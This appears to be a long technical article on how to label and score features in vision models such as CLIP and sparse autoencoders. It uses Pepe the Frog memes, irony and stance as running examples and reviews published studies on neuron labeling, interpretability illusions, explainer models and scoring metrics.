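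"Pepe the Frog" can still be a good label. The decoder adds fᵢdᵢ to its approximation, so an image with a value of 8 gets eight times the contribution of an image with a value of 1. If the three groups have average values of 8, 5 and 1, Pepe images account for about 56% of the feature's total activity. Weak values can also be partly noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a readout along one direction also picks up other features whose directions overlap with it. Some of the green cartoons may activate the feature for that reason. A labeler should report what activates the feature at each strength and not treat every weak image as a counterexample.

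### How Goh and colleagues labeled images by strength

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined images from the whole range of activation for several neurons in CLIP. SAEs were not yet used on vision models, so they studied single neurons, mostly in the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized CLIP image encoder. They called the neurons multimodal because many responded to one subject in several forms. For example, a Spider-Man neuron responded to photographs of the costumed hero, comic drawings and the printed word "spider".

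For each neuron they examined closely, the researchers divided its range of activations into equal intervals. They searched images of the kind CLIP had trained on until they had a fixed number for every interval, which could mean checking millions of images to fill the most extreme ones. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The team labeled more than 1,500 images this way.

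The resulting charts show the probability that an image belongs to a category at each activation strength. They express strength in standard deviations from zero because the raw values have an arbitrary scale, and they include the negative values that ReLU would remove.

Such a chart can miss images that should activate the neuron but don't. If half of all Pepe pictures left a "Pepe neuron" at zero, they would go unnoticed among the millions of other images at zero. For one neuron, Goh and colleagues therefore also collected pictures of particular people from an image search, then measured how strongly each picture activated it.

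"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" labeled about 650 images for a neuron in CLIP that it named after Donald Trump. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him. The neuron responded to photographs, effigies and caricatures of Trump, to "Make America Great Again" hats and to slogans about "The Wall". It responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

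The 90% figure is strong evidence that the neuron responds to Trump as a subject, but not about stance. Supporters wear the hat and critics usually draw the caricatures, and both kinds of image activated the neuron. The category "related to Trump" combines them, so the figure would be the same whether most of the images praised him or mocked him. A labeler who cares about stance has to record it separately, with "can't tell" as an option.

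The same neuron shows why unexpected results need a second sample. It had strongly negative values for images about Black and gay rights, but there were only four of them. The researchers searched the web for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each without looking at their values. The values were reliably between about −3 and −6 standard deviations. Specific symbols such as rainbow flags had more strongly negative values than general ones such as a raised fist.

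The images that most strongly activated a "mental illness" neuron all concerned negative mental states. Words such as "depression" and "anxiety" activated it, as did words for treatment and insults such as "psycho". Sad or stressed faces and pictures of drugs activated it less. At low and middle activations, the neuron represented ordinary negative emotions like sadness, so the label "mental illness" fits its strongest activations better than the rest. Goh and colleagues note that people often say "depressed" without meaning the clinical condition. A meme that uses the word "depression" to joke about exam week would presumably activate this neuron too, though they did not test one.

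The images varied most with activation strength for a neuron that responded most to the word "Ghana". The researchers labeled more than 400 images for it. Those that activated it most strongly contained flags, country names and other national symbols. Images that activated it moderately were much more common and seemed to be mostly about the ethnicity of the people in them. The researchers suggest this is because any picture of a person gives weak evidence about a region, whereas a flag is rare but gives strong evidence. "African countries" would be a reasonable label for the top images, but the neuron may be responding to Black people in most of the images that activate it. Anyone using the label to look for racial bias would need to know that.

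The layer has thousands of neurons, too many for the team to study each one so closely. For a broad survey they used each neuron's strongest images, the printed words that activated it most, and synthetic images optimized to activate it. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that were each interpretable, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. A neuron counted as interpretable if the researchers could make sense of it, whether or not they had checked a short label across its whole range.

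### Topics and cues

Goh and colleagues think of these neurons as the visual equivalent of a language model's topic features, which represent groups of words that tend to occur together. A Barack Obama neuron also responded to Michelle Obama, and a "morning" neuron responded to pictures of breakfast. The researchers warn that calling them "concept neurons" might lead people to read too much into them.

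A neuron could respond to a meme's icon, to the icon's usual captions and to the people those captions mention, even if no single idea connects them. A label that lists the main things the neuron responds to can then be more accurate than one abstract noun, though it may look untidy.

The researchers also warn that emotion neurons respond to cues associated with an emotion, which may not match what anyone in the picture feels. Their "happiness" neuron responded to smiles and to words like "joy", but facial expressions are unreliable evidence of emotion, and a printed emotion word may not describe the person beside it. The frog over the flooded kitchen has a smile and the words "feels good man", so it would probably activate the happiness neuron despite the flood. "Cues for happiness" would be a safer label than "happiness".

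Some labels name only what is visible. One neuron, labeled "silly expression", responded most to peace signs and to "duckface", a pouting pose popularized in online selfies. That label does not require a guess about whether the person feels silly.

### Russia and Pepe the Frog

The same article reports that many CLIP neurons respond to a particular part of the world, and that some of them respond to that part of an unlabeled world map. Goh and colleagues took a linear combination of the neurons that responded to Russia on a map and found that it responded strongly to Pepe the Frog. They describe Pepe as a symbol of American white nationalism that Russia allegedly promoted. Since Russians probably wouldn't see Pepe as a symbol of their country, Goh and colleagues suggest that the combination represents something closer to "Russia as understood by the US."

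The long article reports a strong response only as a side observation and gives no figure. It is still one of the few published cases in which a known meme activates a direction that researchers had named after something else. This activation can mean two quite different things for the label.

**"Russia" is the wrong label.** The researchers chose the neurons by their response to a map, and some neurons respond to a region only as a secondary matter. In the same model, a "cold" neuron responded to the Arctic, and an "angel" neuron responded to California, apparently because of Los Angeles. The Russia combination could include a neuron that is mainly about American internet politics. Its total response to an image x is

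r(x) = Σ_k a_k n_k(x)

where n_k(x) is the response of neuron k and a_k is its weight. Suppose there are five neurons, each with a weight of 0.2. If four of them do not respond to Pepe and the fifth responds at 30 standard deviations, the total is 6. On this account, the link between Russia and Pepe comes from adding the neurons together, and removing the fifth would leave a cleaner direction for Russia.

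**The association is part of what CLIP learned.** If all five neurons respond to Pepe at 6 standard deviations, the total is also 6, but there is no stray neuron to remove. This could easily have happened, because the training data dates from 2019, according to Goh and colleagues, and American news coverage had by then been linking Pepe to the far right and to Trump for several years. If captions also mentioned Russia beside such pictures, representing the two as related could lower CLIP's loss. The model might then have no separate concept of Russia as a Russian would understand it. "Russia" would still be too short a label, and a correct one would have to describe the whole group of associations.

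Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem in which an SAE merges two correlated features into one. They point out that this is an error only relative to a target. A feature that combines Russia and Pepe is a mistake if the target is a list of separate things in the world, but it is correct if the target is the model's own representation and the model itself merges the two. Deciding whether the model merges them requires evidence about its representation beyond how well the SAE reconstructs it.

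A labeler could get some of that evidence with little effort by calculating how much each neuron contributes to the response to Pepe. Testing the frog and far-right symbols separately would help show whether the link depends on the icon or on politics.

It would also help to look beyond the chosen neurons, as the researchers did for another association. They had found a neuron that responded to words about both terrorism and Islam, and wanted to know whether the link was limited to that neuron. They gave CLIP images of printed words and subtracted the average response to 10,000 English words, because its responses to any two images of black text on white are otherwise almost identical. Of all the words that did not contain "terror", "Muslims" was the most similar to "Terrorist", with a cosine similarity of 0.52, so the association clearly extended beyond one neuron. They report no such check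 for the association between Russia and Pepe.

The published evidence therefore does not show which explanation is correct. The learned association seems somewhat more likely, because so many other neurons in CLIP respond to groups of associated things. In its summary of the work, OpenAI describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and warns that CLIP may overgeneralize from common patterns. But the researchers chose the Russia neurons in a way that makes it quite possible they included a stray one.

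The label "Russia" alone would mislead a reader under either account. If a content filter used this direction and flagged a Pepe meme, someone who knew only the label might conclude that the meme had something to do with Russia. Explaining the link by Pepe's far-right use could also be too narrow, because the ADL considers most uses of the meme non-bigoted and the neurons' response does not show which captions connected him with Russia.

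### Convincing patterns in random directions

The examples that activate a direction can look meaningful even when the direction is arbitrary. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a language model that Google released in 2018. They gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each position in the list as a neuron.

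Neuron 221 seemed to mean something different in each of three collections. On Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of pockets and cases.

The researchers then compared neurons with random directions. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether each set was chosen for strong activations or at random.

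| Where the ten sentences came from | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The samples are too small to separate 80% from 82%, but both are far above 14%. A clear pattern in a direction's strongest examples was therefore not evidence that the direction was special. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, so the pattern a labeler found depended heavily on which collection they used.

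Bolukbasi and colleagues give several causes. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ between collections. Sentences close together in that space also tend to be alike, so the ten strongest often share a topic for reasons unrelated to the direction. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others, with averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

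The researchers did find directions with a more general meaning. For each neuron, they checked whether certain words became steadily more or less common as activation increased. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% across all four collections. Most trends a labeler could find in one collection would therefore fail in at least one of the others.

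Memes could produce the same illusion. Copies of a template probably lie close together in an image model's space, so a random direction that happens to point toward them would have a consistent set of top images. Unusual items may make this worse. Among the Quora sentences, the 1% farthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. An odd-looking meme might likewise be a top example for many image features, although nobody appears to have checked. Removing the outlying sentences did not remove the illusion in BERT, so filtering out odd memes would probably not be enough.

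Neurons in CLIP may be less prone to this than neurons in BERT. Goh and colleagues found them easier to interpret than random directions, but this was an impression, not the result of a blind comparison. A labeler can run a blind comparison by mixing in sets of top images from a few random directions and hiding which set is which. If the random sets get equally confident labels, the images alone are weak evidence for any of the labels.

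Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. For a feature that seems to respond to Pepe, a news archive, a general meme forum and LIHKG would be a good start.

### Weak and inactive images for vision SAEs

Training selects SAE features to reconstruct the model's activity, so they are not random directions, but their images still need careful reading. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a CLIP feature that was active on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach. It did not respond to images of the Argentine flag or Machu Picchu, which makes "Brazil" a better label than "South America".

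A search for a similar feature in DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without captions, found one that responded to pictures of Brazil. But the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. A labeler who had tried only pictures of Brazil would have badly mislabeled the feature. The images that activate a feature most are therefore worth keeping as a check on hand-picked ones.

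Using ImageNet images can mislead the labeler, because ImageNet probably contains few memes. A feature that responds to Pepe the Frog on the web might respond most strongly to tree frogs in ImageNet, and the labeler would never see the memes that shaped it.

Images that leave a feature inactive can be as useful as those that activate it. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured this with SAEs for two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They gave a language model with vision, GPT-5.6-Terra, some evidence about a feature and two new images, and asked which image activated the feature more. Each pair looked alike to the vision model as a whole but differed sharply on that feature. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the accuracies for DINOv3:

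| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description based on the top images | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |

Adding low-activation images improved accuracy in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by between 1.7 and 6.9 percentage points. The gains were smallest on ImageNet, where the categories are broad, and larger for birds and cars, where many properties occur together and the images differ in small details. Recognizing a meme's stance is arguably closer to telling similar birds apart than to telling a dog from a bus, so low-activation images may help with memes too.

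Comparing strong and weak examples did not remove every ambiguity. For one bird feature, the comparison suggested pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have represented the tail's pose or flight. Gu and colleagues resolved this by changing the feature's strength and generating an image from the result. Their test also excluded features with more than 20% of their activity on the background. In the flooded kitchen, the water that makes the frog ironic is in the background, so the results may not apply to features that represent such context.

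A feature can also be inactive on an image that fits its label. Shi and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general feature would otherwise cover. In one language model, a feature for words beginning with S was inactive on "short" because a feature specific to that word had absorbed the information. The general feature's top examples can still all fit its label when this happens. If a Pepe feature is inactive on one famous version of the frog, the labeler should check whether that version has its own feature before rejecting the label.

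A good sample therefore needs images from the whole range, but picking them evenly from a large dataset is inefficient because most concepts are rare, and a small random sample may contain no examples of them. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted people to judge labels across all inputs, so they used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and gives each a smaller weight in the final estimate to compensate. This needed about 30 times fewer judgments than uniform sampling for similar accuracy. The best version used another model's predictions of which images fit the label, but choosing images roughly in proportion to the square of their activation also worked well.

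Sampling images in proportion to their squared activation is convenient when the labeler has no label yet. For the invented Pepe feature above, with average strengths of 8, 5 and 1, a sample of 60 active images would contain about 12 strong, 41 medium and 7 weak ones. The labeler could keep one copy of each template, hide the activation values, and add twenty inactive images that closely resemble the active ones. Checking wᵢ·x + bᵢ before the ReLU step helps find these, because images just below zero are near misses. If they include Pepe with a blank expression, the feature may depend on the grin.

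## Writing the label with people or language models

Once a labeler has a good sample of images, a person or a model has to describe what the images share. Interpretability researchers call such a model an explainer. An explainer may receive whole images, captions, a list of candidate words, or a blank image. A meme's stance can disappear in each case, sometimes before the explainer has written anything.

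### Labels from the images themselves

The most direct method is to have a person look at the images and write down the pattern. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, asked annotators to do this in one or two words per feature. They wanted to check automatic names against the answers, and short answers are easy to compare. But an annotator who wrote "happy frog" would have had no room to add that most of the frogs were ironic.

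A vision-language model can write the label from the same images. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used GPT-5.5 to label features of a model that classifies ImageNet photographs. They say they gave it the 25 images that activated each feature most, although the prompt in their appendix has a grid of only nine. They also gave it the activation strengths and asked for a single sentence. Their sample answers were "white and brown dogs", "vibrant yellow and orange colors" and "spiders on a spider web".

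Literal answers like these suit ImageNet. A model that copied their style would label a Pepe feature "grinning green frogs", which is safer than "happiness". It would probably give the same label to a feature that responded only to ironic frogs, because neither the instructions nor the sample answers mention attitude. Feldhus and Kopf note that labels are highly sensitive to the prompt and the choice of explainer, and that language models often write labels that are too broad.

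### Labels from captions

Some researchers caption the images and give a language model the captions instead of the images. Chiaburu and colleagues divided each image into a grid of 16 squares. They had the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5 describe the texture, shapes and colors in each square, and told it to focus only on visual details. A language model from Google's Gemma family then inferred a label from the descriptions and the feature's strength in each square.

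For the flooded kitchen image, one square might produce the description "a curved red line on a green surface" and another "brown, reflective liquid". The lettering could be split across several squares. The irony depends on how the grin, the words and the water relate to each other, and no single description captures that relationship. Gemma could only recover the irony by piecing the scene together from 16 fragments.

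Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captioning may discard visual information and that a fixed grid doesn't take the content of the scene into account. Most of the words in their labels were generic, but the captions did carry information. With one Gemma model, the average correlation between the activity predicted from a label and the feature's actual activity was 0.35, and it fell to about zero when they shuffled the captions. They point out that recent vision-language models could do the whole task without captions.

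Captions of whole images can also leave out the joke. In *SAFE-MEME*, a study of hateful memes that they have since updated with newer models, Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty (2024) discuss an old picture of Black people working in a field. Its text jokes about slavery by calling "farming simulator 1848" the best game of all time. A version of LLaVA 1.5 described the picture as a group of people doing agricultural work by a river, and Nandi and colleagues had to rewrite the description to mention forced labor.

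An explainer given twenty descriptions like the original one might reasonably write "agriculture". A stronger language model would not solve this, because the information is missing from the descriptions.

### Labels from CLIP's nearest text

CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so a labeler can also look up the word closest to a feature. If dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction and T(v) is CLIP's vector for a candidate word or phrase v, the label is

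labelᵢ = argmax_v cos(dᵢ, T(v))

One labeling method selects the entry with the highest cosine similarity from a fixed vocabulary. Wittenmayer and colleagues describe this method and use an improved version to name the features of an SAE trained on CLIP.

In an invented example, three dimensions stand for frogs, happiness and far-right politics, and a Pepe feature has the direction (0.60, 0.64, 0.48). Its similarity is 0.64 to "happiness", 0.60 to "frog" and 0.48 to "far-right politics", so its label is "happiness". Someone who sees only the label can't tell how close the scores were. The label is misleading simply because the vocabulary has no entry for "Pepe the Frog". If it had one, with a vector that points equally in all three directions, that entry would score 0.99 and become the label.

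The method also reproduces CLIP's own associations. If web captions have drawn the frog's direction close to "happiness", the formula gives "happiness" as the label. For the same reason, it might label a direction for Pepe "Russia". These labels would follow from how the formula works, but Wittenmayer and colleagues did not test it on memes.

They found that the basic method fails for detailed features. Some features in their SAE represent coarse information and others add detail, so a detailed feature's direction alone may not resemble any word. They therefore look for parent features, which are usually active wherever the detailed one is, and add the parents' directions and the decoder's bias to the detailed feature's direction, dᵢ, before looking up the nearest text.

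In the invented example, a parent for frogs in general might have the direction (1, 0, 0). Adding this to the feature's direction, without the bias, gives (1.60, 0.64, 0.48). The similarity of this sum is 0.89 to "frog", 0.88 to "Pepe the Frog" and only 0.36 to "happiness". The label is clearly better because it now names an icon rather than an emotion, although "frog" scores slightly higher than the more exact "Pepe the Frog". Stance is no easier to recover, since CLIP's vector for "ironic happiness" may well be close to its vector for "happiness".

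### Turning up a feature on an empty image

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, developed a method that needs no example images. They used vision-language models, in which a vision encoder turns an image into vectors for a language model to read. They gave the encoder a plain white image and changed its activity h at every position in one layer:

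h ← h + αdᵢ

Here α sets how strongly they amplified the feature. They then prompted the language model to describe the highlighted element in the image and used its answer as the label.

The researchers tested each label by generating images from it and checking whether these activated the feature more than random photographs did. For Gemma 3, labels from the empty image scored 0.675 on this test, where 0.5 is chance. Labels from the five top images, with heatmaps showing where the feature was active, scored 0.791. Showing the model those images while turning up the feature gave the best result, 0.838.

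The empty image helps most with an error that Ferrando and colleagues call contextual bias. The explainer described one feature as a bird on a branch among blossoms when it used the feature's top images, but as thin, intertwining branches with dark berries when it used the empty image. The bird was a confounder that often appeared with the branches.

The researchers examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most on another score. For 125 of these features, the label from the top images with heatmaps named an animal, while the empty-image label named a background. When the researchers hid the inactive parts of the images instead, this happened for only 23 features in Gemma 3. These numbers don't show how common the error is overall, because the researchers chose features with large differences. They also used the empty-image labels as the standard of comparison.

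Something similar could happen with a feature that responds to heavy white lettering. If all its top images are Pepe memes, an explainer may write "Pepe the Frog", while the empty image might lead it to write "white block letters". Ferrando and colleagues trained their SAEs on ImageNet, so they did not test such a case.

If an ironic feature responds to a clash between cheerful words and a miserable scene, adding its direction to a white image supplies neither the words nor the scene. The language model might still describe the clash, but it might instead name something vaguely related. Its instructions were to favor a general interpretation, so it would probably choose "cartoon frog" over the name of a particular meme.

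The language model can also describe something that isn't there. When Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 3 the same prompt and white image without amplifying any feature, the two smaller versions described a blank white space, but the largest, with 27 billion parameters, described a stylized bird in flight. This was not typical of the method. In one comparison, labels made by adding random directions scored 0.44 on the generated-image test, while labels for real features scored 0.69. Still, a labeler should run the prompt once without the feature and distrust any label that resembles the result.

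### What the explainer knows about memes

An explainer that sees the whole image can still fail to understand it. Nandi and colleagues asked four models to explain the same three sarcastic memes and three ironic ones, and noted what was wrong with each answer. Counting their notes gives this comparison:

| Model | Missed the joke | Understood the joke but missed a detail | No problem noted |
|---|---|---|---|
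| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

In one of the sarcastic memes, a waitress asks a man if he would like a table, and he orders five carpets. LLaVA interpreted the reply as sincere and described the man as not interested in the table. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 both identified the sarcasm, but neither mentioned that he was treating carpets as food. Another meme pairs a picture of a cat with a joke that somebody's mind is too small to be let out alone. Because of the cat, LLaVA connected the joke with pets that wander off.

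One of the ironic memes shows two gloomy passengers on a bus, one unemployed and one with a job. The two drawings are identical, but Qwen wrote that the passenger with the job seemed more content, apparently relying on what people usually say about jobs. An explainer that consistently made such mistakes could label a feature for workplace despair "job security".

Six memes are too few to estimate error rates, and Nandi and colleagues chose them to illustrate weaknesses. The results are also weak evidence about the best current models, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 are both several generations old. The failures of LLaVA 1.5 remain relevant, though, because Chiaburu and colleagues were still using it for captions in 2026.

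The two stronger models interpreted the slavery meme differently, which may be partly because they were asked different questions. GPT-4o explained the text as a humorous comparison between old farming and modern games, while Gemini 2.5 recognized forced labor. Only Gemini was asked about the historical context suggested by the year and the picture. Even LLaVA, which had described the people as hard-working farmers in another answer, mentioned slavery when asked about the picture's cultural significance.

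A labeler can ask an explainer directly about history and cultural references, but a leading question may encourage the model to find hidden meaning in everything. Nandi and colleagues found that closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 caught most of the implicitly hateful memes but also wrongly flagged many others. A strong explainer might therefore label a harmless frog feature "coded racism" where a weak one would write "cartoon animals".

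An explainer that does not know a meme can describe little beyond what the image shows. It helps if the model can name the template. Gemini 2.5 recognized "Roll Safe", a picture of a man presenting flawed reasoning as a clever idea, and linked it to the joke that unemployed people have every day off. Once the model names a template, a labeler can look it up and check the explanation.

### How often labels miss context

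*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often labels leave out context, though in a language model rather than for images. The study examined all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on one layer of Gemma-2-9b. Each feature had 20 activating texts, five from each of four levels of activation strength, and three labels, one from each explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite).

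Every label had three scores. The detection score measures how well a model can use the label to pick out texts that activate the feature, and the fuzz score measures the same ability for individual words. The embedding score measures how similar the label's meaning is to that of the activating texts.

Three interpretability researchers then used the DECODE software to sort the features. They started by looking for pairs of features that divided one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta" except "state", which had its own feature. Next they decided whether the explainers' labels fit the texts. If the labels did not fit, they decided what had gone wrong. Each expert made between 138 and 168 judgments in about two hours, and a classifier trained on those judgments sorted the remaining features. These are the final shares:

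| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The labels capture what the texts share | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Noisy Activation | The texts share no coherent pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Missed Context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Missed Syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as part of a word | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
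| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The figures for Missed Context are shaky. They cover 731, 243 and 590 features, but the experts had put only two, three and two features in that category by hand. The classifier assigned the rest without using the texts, from 11 numbers per feature that summarized the scores, the agreement between explainers and the activation strengths.

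Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 features that one of them had labeled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. Kim and colleagues consider the results good enough to identify the main source of failure, but not to decide reliably between Missed Context and Missed Syntax for a single feature.

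Missed Context also covers much more than irony. It would include the label "numbers" for a set of texts that were all about baseball. The study gives no separate figure for tone, so the share of labels that miss sarcasm could be far below 1.5%. It could also be higher than the table suggests, because a feature would count as Well-Explained if the expert and all three explainers overlooked the sarcasm in its texts.

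All three experts found Noisy Activation to be by far the most common failure, and this may be the most reliable result. A better explainer would not help with those features. If the images that activate a feature seem to have nothing in common, "no clear pattern" may be the right label.

### The limits of human labelers

People can also lack the knowledge needed to understand a meme. Nandi and colleagues reproduce one about what happens when an "HDB flat" reaches the end of its 99-year lease. Somebody who doesn't know that these flats are public housing in Singapore would struggle to explain the joke. Annotators from the same country and age group may all miss the same reference.

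Expectations affect people as well. One of the experts in the DECODE study read the explainers' phrases before the texts. For one feature the phrase was "missing", and the expert found few examples of it and marked the labels as inadequate. Later, the expert noticed wording such as "citation omitted" and decided that the labels were right. The same expert reversed two other judgments in this way. The other two experts formed their own idea from the texts first and did not have this problem. This compares only three people, but reading the examples first takes no extra work.

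The expert who read the phrases first also said that seeing a chart of the categories so far led them to look for more cases of Missed Context. Someone who has just read about misleading memes may likewise see irony everywhere.

Another expert found surface patterns easier to overlook than meaningful ones. With memes, a labeler might notice the smiles and miss a black border that every image shares.

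Disagreement is common even among specialists. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about how strict to be in calling a feature well explained. In a survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, 16 people described two features and predicted where those features would be active. Most recognized the concepts, branches and water, but their predictions varied widely and were less accurate on average than Gemma's. Judgments about irony could vary more, since branches and water are plain visual concepts.

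### What agreement between explainers proves

Kim and colleagues treat agreement between the three explainers as a sign that a label is reliable, but they warn that explainers may share biases. They split each label into phrases and group phrases with similar meanings. The phrases from one explainer have a total weight of 1. If group k contains phrases from m_k explainers with a combined weight of W_k, the agreement score is

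S = (1/3) Σ_k W_k (m_k − 1)/2

Suppose two explainers label a feature "happy cartoon characters" and the third, which recognizes the meme, labels it "Pepe the Frog". The pair contributes 2 × 1/2 = 1 and the third contributes nothing, so S is 0.33. If the third had also failed to recognize the meme and written "happy cartoon characters", S would rise to 1.

Agreement between explainers is strong evidence for a label only if they tend to make different mistakes. If three explainers are each wrong about 20% of features, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong about only 0.8% of features. But if half of each explainer's mistakes come from memes that none of them can recognize, all three will be wrong about at least 10% of features, and they may well agree on the same wrong label. Explainers trained on similar web text and given the same top images could easily miss the same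 memes.

Labels that agree should be more reliable when they come from methods that use different evidence. Ferrando and colleagues found that labels written from top images scored better on tests with generated images when they resembled the labels written from the empty image. A confounder in the top images, such as the bird on the branch, is less likely to appear in both labels. But the same language model wrote both sets, so comparing them may not reveal that the model fails to recognize a meme.

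### Recording icon, topic and stance separately

A labeler can avoid many of these problems by recording what is in the images, what they are about and what attitude they express as three separate entries. This is what the record might look like for an invented feature and a sample of 60 active images:

| Entry | What the labeler found |
|---|---|
| Icon | Pepe the Frog in 57 images, 31 of them with a grin |
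| Topic | Everyday complaints in 22, politics in 14, something else or no clear topic in 24 |
| Stance | Ironic in 24, sincere in 11, mocking in 5, reporting in 4, can't tell in 16 |
| Short label | Pepe the Frog, in various moods and on various topics |

The following steps produce such a record:

1. Look at the images before reading any proposed label. Show each one whole, with its web caption and source if they are available.
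2. Write down the icon in each image and look up any that might be a meme. Ask somebody who knows the community it comes from, if possible.
3. Record the topic and the stance separately. Give a reason for each judgment about stance, such as a cheerful phrase over a bad scene, and use "can't tell" freely.
4. Have a second person do the same without seeing the first person's answers. Keep the disagreements in the record.
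5. Ask an explainer about icon, topic and stance in three separate questions, and let it answer "can't tell" too. If the feature belongs to a vision-language model's image encoder, also try the empty image.
6. Fill in the same entries for inactive images that resemble the active ones.
7. Put something in the short label only if it is clearly more common in the active images than in the inactive ones.

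In the example, 40% of the active images are ironic. If 40% of the inactive images from the same forum are ironic too, the irony probably comes from the forum, and the short label should leave it out.

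## Scoring a label and what the score misses

Researchers usually test a feature's label by giving it to a model called the scorer, which tries to predict from the label alone where the feature is active. The difficulty of this task depends on the inactive examples that the scorer has to reject. If none of them resembles the active ones, a wrong label can get a very good score.

### Four kinds of score

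*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compares the common scores for features in language models, where the examples are texts.

For a detection score, the scorer reads the label and five texts in random order. It answers 1 for each text that fits the label and 0 for each that doesn't, and the score is the share of correct answers. Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 texts that activated it and 100 random texts that did not. To choose the activating texts, they ranked candidates by activation strength and took ten from each tenth of the ranking.

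In fuzzing, the software marks some words in each text, and the scorer decides whether every marked word fits the label. The marked words are the ones that activate the feature in positive examples and other words in negative examples. A label that names the right sort of word but the wrong context can do well on this test. One label, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone, scored 0.9 for fuzzing but only 0.43 for detection. The scorer accepted phrases such as "is needed" when they were marked, but it could not pick out the activating texts without the marks.

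To compute an embedding score, a small model turns the label and each text into vectors, without having to answer questions. The score is the probability that a random active text is closer to the label than a random inactive one. Suppose three active texts have similarities of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.40 to the label, and three inactive texts have 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. The active text is closer in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the score is 0.89.

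Simulation is the oldest of the four scoring methods. The scorer predicts how strongly the feature responds to each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. Most negative examples are therefore words that don't activate the feature, in texts where other words do. To save money, researchers often use the texts that activate the feature most, plus some random ones.

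Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels described particular texts, and compared the ratings with the scores:

| Score | Usual negative examples | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Random inactive texts | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Texts with the wrong words marked | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Random inactive texts | 0.32 |
| Simulation | Inactive words in the same texts, often with random texts added | 0.60 |

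Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, and embedding costs even less. Human raters judged how well a label described a text, but not whether it also described texts that don't activate the feature. The scores' correlations with these ratings are therefore weak evidence that any of the scores would catch a label that is too broad.

Detection is easy to adapt to images because a vision-language model can take pictures as input instead of text. An embedding score could use CLIP to compare the label with each image. But if CLIP places the grinning frog close to the word "happiness", that label would score well for the same reason the nearest-text method chose it.

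### Two labels for a frog feature

In this invented example, a feature is active on every image of a cartoon frog and on nothing else. Label A is "cartoon frog", which is correct. Label B is "hateful use of the frog", which is wrong because harmless frogs activate the feature too. A scorer that never misjudges an image tests both labels by detection, with random images as negative examples. The score is balanced accuracy:

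½ × (share of active images that fit the label + share of inactive images that do not fit it)

None of the random images contains a cartoon frog, so both labels score 1.0 on the inactive half. Label A also fits every active image, so its overall score is 1.0. Label B's score depends on which active images are in the test. If 95% of them are hateful, as may happen among the images that activate the feature most strongly, B scores (0.95 + 1)/2 = 0.975. If 60% are hateful, it scores 0.80.

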